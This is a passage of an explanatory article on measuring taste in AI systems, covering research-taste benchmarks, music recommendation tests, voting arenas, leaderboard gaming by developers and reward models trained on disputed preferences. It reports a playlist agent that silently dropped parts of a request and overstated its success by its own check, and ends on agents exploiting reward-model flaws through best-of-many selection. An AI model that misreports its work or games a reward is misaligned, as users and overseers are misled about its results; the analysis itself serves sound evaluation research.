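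They then tested whether better choices led to better work. An agent attempted 41 software tasks with notes about forks from earlier attempts at the same tasks. Each note recommended the option that the trained model preferred. The agent succeeded 33.7% of the time with these notes, 14.6% without notes, and 39.0% with notes that always recommended the right option. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the trained model's judgment, because the notes also described where earlier attempts had gone wrong and included an instruction to run tests before submitting, which could have helped on their own. Comparing these results with notes based on the untrained model's choices, or on coin tosses, would have isolated the effect of the training.

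### Citations as a doubtful outcome

A software test gives the same result whoever runs it, but many other outcomes, such as citations, are made up of people's choices. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) measured research taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving the reasoning of language models and ranked them by the citations they gained per month over 15 months. Models read summaries of the papers' ideas and chose between them in pairs. Their score was the correlation between the ranking these choices produced and the ranking by citations.

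Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, it scored only 0.525. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models did not have superhuman research taste, but they had no human score for comparison, and people may be just as bad at predicting citations. The sample is also so small that a random ranking of the 38 papers would reach a correlation of 0.2 or more about one time in nine.

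Mahajan and colleagues themselves suspect the measure is flawed. Citations may reflect the authors' fame or access to computing power more than a good choice of project. Every paper in the sample had been published and had at least 20 citations, so the test could not show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. Citation velocity resembles Hume's test of time, but 15 months gives fashion and reputation much less time to fade.

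*IdeaTaste* gives a reason to doubt another outcome measure, how well a model's proposals match papers the field later publishes. Of the six models compared, Llama 4 Scout wrote the proposals that best matched later papers. But reviewers who did not know who wrote each proposal gave Llama's an average rating of 22.5 out of 100, the lowest of the six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest papers and got the highest rating, 46.9. The review covered only 16 proposals per model, but the result suggests that a model can score well on matching by proposing what many people would have done anyway.

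The reviewers also rated proposals that no later paper matched, which could have been good ideas that the field overlooked. They expected these to succeed less often than the matched proposals (46.6 against 54.2 out of 100), but rated the two groups almost the same overall (37.9 and 39.2). A match with later work may therefore be some evidence that an idea is practical, but little evidence of its overall quality.

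### Predicting what one person will endorse

A test can ask an agent to predict whether Chiara will recommend an album in July. At the end of the month, anyone can check the answer, whether or not they like the album, even though there may be no answer to whether the album is good that everyone has to accept. Nobody has to combine conflicting preferences into one ranking, and the agent has to predict Chiara's private taste, which is treated as error when a panel's ratings are averaged.

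In a 2026 trial, Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* tested agents on questions of this kind about five prolific Twitter users. An AI model collected 980 items by searching posts from July 2024 for specific things that people had endorsed, such as books, films and organisations. About a fifth of each user's items came from their own posts, and the rest came from the accounts they replied to most. The agent had to give the probability that the user would endorse each item, reject it or do neither. It could search the user's posts up to June 2024, but not the web.

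Always answering "neither" would be right 80% of the time, so accuracy alone says little. A better measure compares the squared error of the agent's probabilities with that of a forecast that gives every item the same probabilities, based on how common each answer is:

skill = 1 − (agent's squared error / constant forecast's squared error)

With a plain description of the task, every model scored below zero, which is worse than the constant forecast. The models were too confident when they had little evidence. A coding agent studied the logs and rewrote the instructions twice, and Opus 4.7 then reached a skill of 0.25 and an accuracy of 85%. Alexandre spent an hour studying each user and then made predictions by hand, which was also difficult.

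Opus 4.7 could raise the share of endorsed items from 20% to about 70% if used as a filter. That would help someone who has more recommendations than they have time for, but the trial probably overstates how well an agent would do with a new person. The trial apparently tested the rewritten instructions on the same five users whose logs had shaped them. The models also came out long after July 2024, so their training data may include some of the posts.

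The rewriting also changed the question, because the final instructions told the agent to predict who had written the post about each item. An album that a user loves but never mentions counts as "neither", and an agent can do well by noticing that an item sounds more like one of the user's friends. The question still has an answer, but it concerns only the part of people's taste that they share in public, which leaves out songs they enjoy privately but would never recommend to a colleague.

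### Whether the outcome is what people value

An outcome test measures taste only to the extent that people value the outcome. Such a test is fairly easy to defend for research efficiency, because laboratories want a lower error for the same computing time, and a rival laboratory that doubted the result could measure the error again. But someone still has to decide whether the problem deserves the computing time.

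A poem also has outcomes, such as sales, prizes and the number of people who memorize it. But a reader can think highly of a poem that sold poorly without being wrong about the poem or its sales. Choosing one of these outcomes as the measure of quality would itself be a judgment of taste, and critics who disagree about the poem would probably disagree about the measure too.

The restaurant could judge a playlist by the night's takings, and a music service could use skips and repeat plays. A faster playlist might make guests eat quickly and leave, which on a busy night would earn the owner more, though the guests may enjoy the evening less. Chiara and David could agree that takings are a fair test of what the owner wants and still disagree about which playlist is better.

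The outcome may also be too noisy to use. If takings typically vary by 15% from one evening to the next, and one playlist raises them by 3%, the restaurant would need about 390 evenings with each playlist to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would take more than two years, and the menu and the guests would change long before it ended.

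## Evidence from working music services and public votes

A music service with millions of listeners can compare two recommendation systems in weeks, whereas a restaurant would need two years of sales data to compare two playlists. Some services also employ curators, who reject unsuitable tracks as part of their normal work. Records of listening and of curators' rejections come from people using real products, so they are less artificial than laboratory tests, but many things besides taste affect them.

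### What Feed.fm's curators rejected

Feed.fm, which supplies licensed music to other companies' apps, has a system that can recommend songs that sound like a given song. An audio model turns every track into 512 numbers, and the system returns the tracks whose numbers are closest to those of the given song. The system does not use listeners' behaviour, so the company relies on curators to find its mistakes.

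*Nearest but Not Dearest* (Sandler, 2026) reports how four professional curators judged these recommendations. The company drew 400 songs at random from its catalogue and divided them among the curators, who judged the three closest matches to each song. They rejected 458 of the 1,200 matches (38%) and chose one reason for each rejection.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 168 | 37% |
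| Holiday music | 68 | 15% |
| Wrong language | 67 | 15% |
| Tempo | 52 | 11% |
| Mood | 33 | 7% |
| Other context, such as explicit lyrics or children's music | 34 | 7% |
| Unclassified | 36 | 8% |

Of the rejections, 55% were for style, tempo or mood, which concern how a track sounds. Another 37% were for context, as when the system recommended a Christmas standard for a modern electro-funk song because the horns and rhythm were similar. The system's similarity scores did little to identify such mistakes. When an accepted match was compared with a rejected one, the accepted match had the higher score only 64% of the time, and rejected holiday songs scored about as high as tracks rejected for style.

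The rejection rate is slightly uncertain because 51 of the 1,200 judgments lacked a clear verdict or a reason. If all 51 were rejections, the rate would be 42%.

Two of the curators also judged the same 134 matches and disagreed on 36 (kappa 0.45, confidence interval 0.30 to 0.60). Of those 36 disagreements, 27 were about sound. Only about 20 would be expected from the mix of reasons in the table, so the curators probably disagree more about sound than about context. Two experienced curators can reasonably differ on whether one ballad is close enough in style to another, whereas anyone can check whether a song is in Spanish.

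### Broken rules and differences of taste

Separating these two kinds of rejection helps an evaluator because they need different fixes. For rejections based on context, Feed.fm spent days adding a filter that removes tracks by language, season and similar tags before the system ranks them. For rejections based on sound, it spent weeks using the curators' verdicts to train a small addition to the audio model that moves accepted tracks closer to the original song and rejected ones further away. A team that counted all rejections together might have spent those weeks trying to train the audio model to reject Christmas songs, even though they do sound like the songs they matched.

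The same separation makes it easier to compare agents. Suppose the restaurant's curators reject ten songs from one agent's playlist because they are Christmas music in July, and ten from another's because David finds them too familiar. Both agents have the same number of rejections, but better tags would fix the first playlist, while the second may already be what Chiara wants.

Choosing the rules is still partly a matter of taste. A restaurant may like Spanish songs mixed with English ones, and Sandler's context group includes tracks that a curator considered not popular enough. Once somebody has set a rule, applying it is mostly a question of fact, but filtering also requires accurate tags and complete rules. With the filter in place, the curators still rejected 120 tracks for context, down from 169.

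### Judging the same songs again

About a month later, after both changes, the curators judged 1,200 recommendations for the same 400 songs and rejected 346, or 29%. Only 269 songs had complete judgments in both rounds. Of these, 76 went from at least one rejection to none, and 27 went from none to at least one.

The test was unblinded, so the curators may have been more generous because they expected the system to have improved. Feed.fm could have avoided this by mixing old and new recommendations in random order without labels.

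The system had also learned from the curators' verdicts on these same songs, so it could have improved by memorising them. Suppose Feed.fm had instead banned the 458 rejected matches and replaced each with the next closest track. If the curators rejected 38% of the replacements and repeated their other verdicts, they would reject about 175 tracks, or 15%. Banning the rejected matches could therefore have beaten the actual result without the system learning anything about other songs. Sandler acknowledges that the second round did not test the system on new songs. Such a test would be needed to show that it had learned the curators' taste.

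The study also doesn't show how much each change contributed. Removing a Christmas song makes room for another track, which a curator might accept or reject for its style, so the filter can affect both counts. Sandler suggests running the old lists through the new filter and introducing later changes one at a time. Nobody has yet tested whether listeners prefer the tracks the curators accept.

### Hidden tracks as right answers

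Listeners' own playlists are a cheaper source of gold labels. For the 2018 RecSys Challenge, a competition for recommendation systems, Spotify released a million user-made playlists. Teams received another 10,000 playlists with tracks hidden and proposed 500 tracks to continue each one. The organisers scored each proposal mainly by how many of the hidden tracks it contained and how high it ranked them.

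Anyone can check such a score, but it counts every track the user left out as a wrong answer. Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 tracks that Chiara would gladly add to a dinner playlist, and she has added ten of them. An agent that picks ten of the 1,000 at random has made only good choices, but on average it will match 0.1 of her tracks. Picking famous songs would probably score better, because people can only add songs they know. The test therefore measures how well a system predicts people's habits, which is useful for finishing someone's playlist but less so for finding new music for a restaurant.

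### What skips and A/B tests measure

Skips avoid this problem because they record reactions to tracks that a system played. But their meaning is often unclear. A listener may skip a song they love because they heard it an hour ago, or skip nothing because they have left the room. These causes should affect two large, randomly chosen groups of listeners about equally, so skips are better for comparing systems than for judging single tracks. Sandler cites an industry report in which Amazon Music's skip rate fell by 7.8% and its streams rose by 4.6% after it received more detailed genre and mood data.

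Services make such comparisons with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in behaviour to the change as a whole, but not to one part of it. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that suggested unfamiliar artists to YouTube Music users and wrote a personal explanation for each suggestion. Engagement with that section of the home page rose by 22%. The researchers then switched off one feature at a time. Most of the gain disappeared when they removed the explanations, even though the pool of suggestions was unchanged, but engagement stayed about the same when they removed the new source of artists.

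The model improved on the old system mainly in how it presented artists, but the 22% alone could be mistaken for evidence that it had better taste in them. The new suggestions did contribute to music discovery, a separate measure that fell when the researchers removed either feature. A gain from better presentation would not help the restaurant's guests, who see no explanations.

*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test of a whole agent on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. The agent interprets a user's typed request, chooses search tools, checks their results and assembles a playlist. About a million users took part for just over a month. Half had the agent as well as the service's usual playlists, and the other half had only the playlists. With the agent, a measure of retention rose by more than 2 percentage points and a measure of engagement rose by more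 than a minute.

Wang and colleagues do not define either measure or give margins of error, and they acknowledge that novelty may explain part of the gain. The test also compared having the agent with having no agent, so an agent with mediocre taste could have produced the same gain by making playlists easier to create.

Their other tests mostly cover mistakes that can be checked against a right answer, such as taking a request for the Toto song "Africa" to mean the continent. The test set had 298 requests, chosen to include many hard cases. On a subset that referred to particular artists or songs, checks against the catalogue and users' behaviour reduced such mistakes from 17.4% to 9.6%. When a search found too little, the agent revised its plan and tried again, and by its own check it succeeded in 59% of these cases. A manual review found that only 77% of those successes kept the core of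 the request, which lowers the success rate to about 46%. Asked for slow 1960s rock sung in Mongolian by women, the agent returned twenty tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock and ignored the decade, language, singers' sex and tempo without saying so. None of these figures measures whether a playlist that fits the request is good.

### Qualities that belong to the whole list

Feed.fm's curators judged each match separately against the original song. A playlist made entirely of accepted matches could still be monotonous, because variety depends on how the tracks relate to one another.

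*Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2021) tested how far people agree about variety by asking 115 people to compare pairs of lists, each with four electronic tracks, and choose the more diverse one. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for two pairs with an obvious difference but only 0.23 for two with a subtle one. Across all four pairs, listeners who knew electronic music well agreed less than those who knew little about it (0.30 against 0.45), perhaps because they noticed more differences between the tracks.

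The researchers also calculated diversity from features of the recordings, using either the average distance between tracks in a list or the distance between the two most similar tracks. These measures can conflict because a list with two nearly identical tracks and two very different ones has a high average distance but a low minimum. For features such as mood and the presence of a voice, the two measures ranked the lists in opposite order in both subtle pairs, and more listeners chose the list with the higher average each time. Two pairs are too few to establish that people generally judge variety this way.

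When other lists also showed the artists, and participants had to consider the diversity of both tracks and artists, kappa fell to 0.10. They had no rule for weighing one against the other, much as curators have no fixed rule for weighing variety against a consistent mood. Participants judged only which list was more diverse, not which was better. An evaluator who wants to know how much variety suits a dinner has to ask that separately, after people have heard the whole playlist.

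### How popularity depends on other listeners

Play counts and downloads summarise the choices of many people. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested them as measures of quality in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

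Every group started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became popular in different groups. The songs that did best among people who saw no download counts rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well. For the songs in between, almost any result was possible. Listing songs in order of downloads strengthened the social influence and made success both more unequal and harder to predict.

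Running the same market again could have produced a different hit, even though the chart from any one group would have seemed to show what hundreds of listeners preferred. Adding more listeners to that group would not have solved the problem, because they would have followed the choices already made.

The downloads of people who saw no counts are better evidence of what listeners like. But they measure the average taste of the website's visitors, so a song that a few people love may do badly. On a real service, charts and recommendations also keep showing listeners songs that are already popular. If an agent chooses the restaurant's music by play counts, it will probably avoid the worst songs, but its choices among the rest will partly reflect which songs happened to become popular early.

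### Who votes in Music Arena

Public voting sites avoid this influence by hiding other people's choices. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where anyone can request a piece of music and compare the results of two AI systems. The site delivers both tracks at the same time and hides the systems' names and the tracks' lengths. After listening to at least four seconds of each, the user can choose either track, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site's developers plan to rank the systems with a Bradley–Terry model or a similar formula.

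The voters choose their own requests, which makes the test more realistic than a laboratory study, but they are also self-selected. Kim and colleagues expect them to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. They may have different tastes from a restaurant's guests and listen for different things. The site gives each user an anonymous code, so researchers can at least study whether the same person votes consistently.

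Voters also seem to treat the two tracks differently. In *Music Arena*, the median listening time for the first track is three times that for the second, according to slides by Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025). *APEX* (2026) used 1,259 decisive votes from the site's last four months of data, which split 674 to 585 between the two positions. If systems appear in each position at random, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. The votes are also spread across the 28 possible pairs of eight systems, which leaves about 45 votes per pair and a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for each pair's result.

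A single vote can combine several judgments. Kim and colleagues publish an example in which a user asked for a Celtic punk song. The user liked the lyrics of a 30-second track but preferred a track of over three minutes for its sound quality, although its style was not quite right. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) suggests that this preference is typical. It used a model to score tracks for musical quality and for how well they matched the request, and the site's votes followed the quality scores far more closely than the match scores. This may be partly because the model is worse at judging the match. Still, the winner of such a vote may not follow a restaurant's strict brief.

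A separate site, also called Music Arena, lets members of the public vote but counts only votes by selected evaluators towards its ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. They have to hear at least ten seconds of each track, and the site adjusts the tracks to a similar loudness so that louder ones have no advantage. These rules probably reduce careless voting, but the ranking reflects the taste of the selected evaluators instead of the public's, and the company does not explain how it chooses them.

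### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a similar voting site for chatbots, and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the site.

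Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the highest is expected to exceed that average by about 0.56σ for two versions, 1.5σ for ten and 2σ for 27. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

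In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer would benefit from this noise by publishing the higher of the two scores. With margins of about 21 points, the expected gain from testing two identical copies and publishing the higher score is about 6 points.

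The larger dispute is over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the body of their paper. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. Most of the disagreement is about how much scores vary between versions. By the calculation above, LMArena's estimate implies a σ of about 5, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a σ of about 27.

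If that variation is only noise, the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release, as LMArena says. If voters actually prefer one version, its lead will last. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the developer find its best model, though it is the best only by the taste of the people who vote there. A company that tested 27 playlist agents on Music Arena and released the winner would have found the one that voters there like most, which may not be the one that suits a restaurant.

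LMArena also said that any developer could test several versions and that it had published its policy in March 2024. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's initial replies had not addressed the selective publication of scores. The operators then promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The site is now called Arena, and its policy, updated in April 2026, treats the scores of all privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Waiting for new votes addresses the noise in the scores, but readers of the ranking would also need to know how many versions each developer had tried.

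## Reward models trained on disputed preferences

Developers use votes like those on Arena both to rank systems and to train reward models. A reward model scores work that nobody has voted on, so an agent could use one to choose among hundreds of candidate playlists before a curator hears any of them. How reliable those scores are depends on how training handles conflicting votes.

### The pairwise loss

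To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a trained language or audio model and replaces its normal output with a single number, the score r. The training data are pairs in which a person chose one item and rejected the other. Each vote adds a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen item wins. If the two scores are equal, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen item scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training changes the scores in many small steps to lower the average loss.

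Suppose 100 curators compare playlists A and B, and 60 choose A. During training, each vote for A widens A's score lead in proportion to the probability the reward model gives B, and each vote for B narrows it in proportion to the probability the model gives A. These changes cancel when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, because 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6. The score gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. In a real model, the gap also depends on other pairs, since the same weights produce every score.

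Very different panels can produce this 60–40 split:

| Panel | Votes for A | Score gap | Two curators disagree | A curator's repeated vote differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided taste: 60 always choose A and 40 always choose B | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 0% |
| Careless rating: all prefer A but pick at random on 80% of votes | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 48% |
| Forced choice: 20 always choose A and 80 have no preference, so they pick at random | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 40% |

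Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no method can distinguish such panels using only anonymous votes for A or B, however many votes there are. As with scores, asking the same people again reveals divided taste. The difference between the last two columns is 48 points for divided taste and zero for careless rating. It is only 8 points for the forced choice, which could easily be mistaken for carelessness, and this is another reason to let curators answer "no preference". Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated votes on a smaller sample to keep the cost down. They tested their method only on synthetic data.

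In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements in preference data to factors like vague requests and the style of the answers, so annotator carelessness is probably not the usual cause.

If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the loss for A's single "win" keeps falling as A's lead grows, so no finite gap is best. One remedy is label smoothing, which treats every verdict as slightly uncertain. *CMI-RewardBench* used it to train a music reward model on verdicts from an AI judge, counting each verdict as 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. Without smoothing, the model was often confidently wrong. Its loss on human votes at first rose above 1.2, while giving every pair a 50–50 chance would have produced a loss of 0.69. After further training on human votes, accuracy on musical quality was 77.8% with smoothing and 75.2% without. But a 90–10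 target implies a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for every pair, whether the original panel was unanimous or split 60 to 40.

### When two groups want opposite things

Suppose the 60 curators who chose A always want familiar songs and the 40 who chose B always want unfamiliar ones. The reward model scores every familiar playlist 0.41 higher than an otherwise equal unfamiliar one. An agent that submits its highest-scoring playlist will therefore submit a familiar one every time, and the 40 curators will never get what they want. If the votes had come from the careless panel, the same choice would have suited all 100 curators.

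The score gap also doesn't show how strongly people feel, because developers in effect rank options by how often they win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. Repeated votes can help here too. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more, with each person following their own Bradley–Terry model. Say 60 guests choose A on 90% of their votes and 40 guests choose B on 99% of theirs. A wins 54% of all votes, but under this model the 60 prefer A by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the 40 prefer B by ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so B is better on average by about 0.5.

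Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats needed per person grows slowly as the options get closer in average utility. Each halving of the difference adds roughly a fixed number of repeats. Even so, existing data contain too few votes per person. An early set of votes from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes by 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also treats an inconsistent guest as one who cares little, so it would give too little weight to a careless guest with strong preferences.

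### How well reward models predict taste

A low score on a test of taste can mean that the model is weak or that people disagree about the labels. Four tests illustrate how hard it is to tell which. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, mostly creative writing. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) used people's votes on LMArena about answers to creative and everyday requests. *CMI-RewardBench* includes 500 pairs of AI-generated music clips that people compared for the benchmark. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories.

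| Test | Score from guessing | Model scores | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* | 50% | Standard reward models: 52.7% on average. Reward models that reason first: 65% on average | Not published |
| Jia and colleagues | 50% | Reward models: 60.0% to 68.7% | Not measured on these votes |
| *CMI-RewardBench*, musical quality | 50% | Gemini 3 Pro: 65.8%. Specialised reward model: 78.2% | 75.2% |
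| Xia and colleagues | 25% | Best existing model: 66.3%. Specialised reward model: 75.0% | Not published |

Disputed labels are unlikely to be the main reason standard reward models score poorly on WritingPreferenceBench. The benchmark excluded texts with serious errors, and three raters scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair was included only if at least two raters agreed on the better text and the scores were at least one point apart. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so few pairs were close calls. However, the raters had spent eight hours learning a rubric that rewarded originality, and the reward models were not shown that rubric. Their low scores may partly reflect a mismatch with the rubric rather than with readers' taste in general.

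The organisers contrast the 52.7% with scores of 95% on RewardBench, an older test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. They attribute the drop to removing cues such as grammar, factual errors and length. But the two tests use different texts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those cues. The organisers also did not remove length completely, since the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

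The four standard models' scores also vary widely around their average. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, well above guessing. Two others have identical published English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, though leaving one out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

The reasoning models' advantage is less clear than one model's headline score of 81.8% in English suggests. The three models that write out their reasoning before scoring averaged about 65% across both languages. Among general-purpose AI judges, those with extra reasoning did no better than the rest, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English. The successful reward models may have benefited more from their training than from reasoning itself.

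Jia and colleagues did much less filtering, so disputed labels could explain more of their result. The seven reward models they compared scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a test where most answers were either correct or incorrect, but between 60.0% and 68.7% on the LMArena votes. Each label was one user's vote, and when two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs, they considered both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases.

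The researchers link the apparent limit of about 70% to earlier findings that people agree on 70% to 80% of such labels. But the earlier formula gives a ceiling of about 82% if two people agree 70% of the time, and 89% if they agree 80% of the time. By those figures, the models still had plenty of room to improve. If people agreed on only 60% of these more subjective pairs, the ceiling would be about 72% and the best model would nearly have reached it. A second vote on a few hundred of the pairs would help show how close the models came to the ceiling.

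The music test included such a check, in which three annotators relabelled all 500 pairs and matched the original labels on musical quality 75.2% of the time. The specialised reward model's 78.2% is about the same as this human figure, given a margin of error of about 4 points. A model might still score higher, because the ceiling formula gives a limit of about 85%. Gemini 3 Pro's 65.8% is well below the human figure, so disputed labels alone cannot explain it. However, the reward model tends to score classical, jazz and pop higher than electronic and experimental music, so a restaurant that asked for ambient electronic music might get a poor selection if an agent mixed genres and relied on those scores.

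The main doubt about the story labels is whose taste they represent. Of the 1,133 labels, 509 name a human-written story as the best. The researchers assumed the human-written story was best, asked annotators to confirm this, and dropped 91 cases in which the annotators were unsure. Another 394 labels come from the combined scores of four AI models. People checked these, but the researchers kept the AI ranking when the checkers could not decide. Only the remaining 230 labels come from people ranking all the stories themselves.

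A model could therefore do well by recognising human writing and otherwise agreeing with AI judges. Using an existing scoring method, an AI judge matched 94% of the labels when all four stories were AI-generated but only 54% when one was human-written. The specialised model's training data included many stories by people alongside weaker AI rewrites. Xia and colleagues found that the model favoured stories with unusually varied sentence lengths, a feature of human writing, and acknowledge that it may treat this as a sign of quality. The model's score of 75.0% is a real improvement on the test, but it is uncertain how much of that improvement reflects better judgment of stories.

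### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

A model can learn to predict how each person would vote instead of learning one score for everyone. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) does this for judgments of whether online comments are toxic. Its model predicts an annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's identity, and details such as gender, race and politics. A website's moderator then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the data, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict.

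The method requires many ratings from each person and a record of who gave each one. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of more than 17,000 annotators who had each rated at least 20 comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's average error for an individual was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. When the model was given annotators' group details but not their identities, the error was 0.81. Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals, which suggests that a restaurant could not predict David's taste well from his age and nationality alone.

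The error for the average verdict of ten people fell from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

The main technical objection is that the model fills gaps in its data using data from similar people. If few annotators resemble David, the opinion it predicts for him may be closer to Chiara's. The political objection is that somebody has to allocate the seats. For the restaurant, giving eight seats to people like Chiara and four to people like David would settle the dispute about familiar songs in Chiara's favour, although everyone could at least see that it had.

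### Scoring by criteria or by person

A reward model can also take a statement of what the user wants as input. To train one, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each request and its two answers, then write one set of criteria favouring each answer. Each pair of answers became two training examples with opposite verdicts. On new pairs, including some with altered criteria, their 4-billion-parameter model chose the right answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1.

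A reward model with criteria that users can change at any time doesn't need data on who voted. In one such model's ranking of twelve language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last for detailed analysis and first for concise answers.

The objection is that GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing the answers, so the criteria described the differences that decided the choice. A restaurant has to write its criteria before it hears any playlists, and "familiar songs" doesn't help if two playlists contain equally many. Comparing the answers side by side also mattered, since a version that scored each answer separately, as an ordinary reward model does, was right only about 71% of the time.

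Another option is to learn from a person's own choices. A common method gives each item a set of features and calculates

score for person u = (w + δᵤ) · features

where w holds the weights that everyone shares and δᵤ holds person u's departures from them. Chiara's δ would add weight to familiarity and David's would subtract it. The model learns w from everybody's votes and δᵤ from one person's, so it needs several votes from each. That is often the obstacle. The researchers behind *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare such methods on only one of their groups of datasets, because in the others every request came from a different user, with no preference labels.

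*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) estimates how much reward models could gain from information about the user. Models without this information were right 70% to 75% of the time, while a model given the user's actual criteria was right 98% to 99% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preference. A real system would probably gain less, because that model was given the criteria that defined the right answer, whereas a system like Spotify's judge has to infer preferences from listening history.

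Higher accuracy alone does not prove that a model has learned anyone's personal taste, because the extra votes may just have improved the shared weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a good check for this, scoring one user's choices with another user's weights. If David's weights predict Chiara's choices as well as her own do, the model has learned nothing specific to her.

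### Reward models that reproduce the split

If nobody recorded which rater cast which vote, a developer can still train several reward models that together reproduce the split in opinion. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each model a weight and require the total weight of the models that prefer A to match the share of raters who do. For the 60–40 pair, one model with a weight of 0.6 could prefer A and another with a weight of 0.4 could prefer B. An agent could then make a playlist with each model and rotate the playlists in proportion to the weights.

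The researchers trained the models one at a time. The first learned from the vote shares, and each later one concentrated on the pairs that the existing set predicted badly. They then recalculated the weights. The method needs several votes on each pair because a single vote cannot show a split. On four datasets, with an average of 3.5 to 10 ratings per pair, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always backs one side. One dataset used scores from AI models instead of human ratings.

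That comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because a model that always predicts A on a 60–40 pair has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, however good it is. An ordinary reward model with a score gap of 0.41 also predicts the 60–40 split if its developer converts the gap to a probability. The set adds several consistent points of view from which to make different playlists.

Those points of view may not match any actual voter's, because without the voters' identities, the data cannot show whether the 40% who reject one familiar playlist are the same people who reject the next. The method also counts careless votes as differences in taste. If the 60–40 split came from the careless panel, the set would still include a model that scores B above A, and the restaurant would play B 40% of the time to guests who all prefer A.

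Matching how preferences split on every pair also does not guarantee the right choice from a larger selection, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose half the curators rank three playlists A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the curators were divided equally among all six rankings, every pair would still split 50–50, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. A restaurant deciding whether to keep B would have to ask the curators for full rankings, or at least for their favourite of the three.

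## What happens when a system is trained to raise a taste score

A reward model that ranks existing playlists well can still lead an agent to make bad new ones. Suppose one playlist in 100 has a flaw that guests hate but the model scores very highly, such as applause at the end of every song. Only 2% of random pairs include a flawed playlist, so the flaw can lower the model's accuracy on pairs by at most 2 percentage points. But if an agent makes 300 playlists and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 95% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case the agent will submit a flawed playlist.

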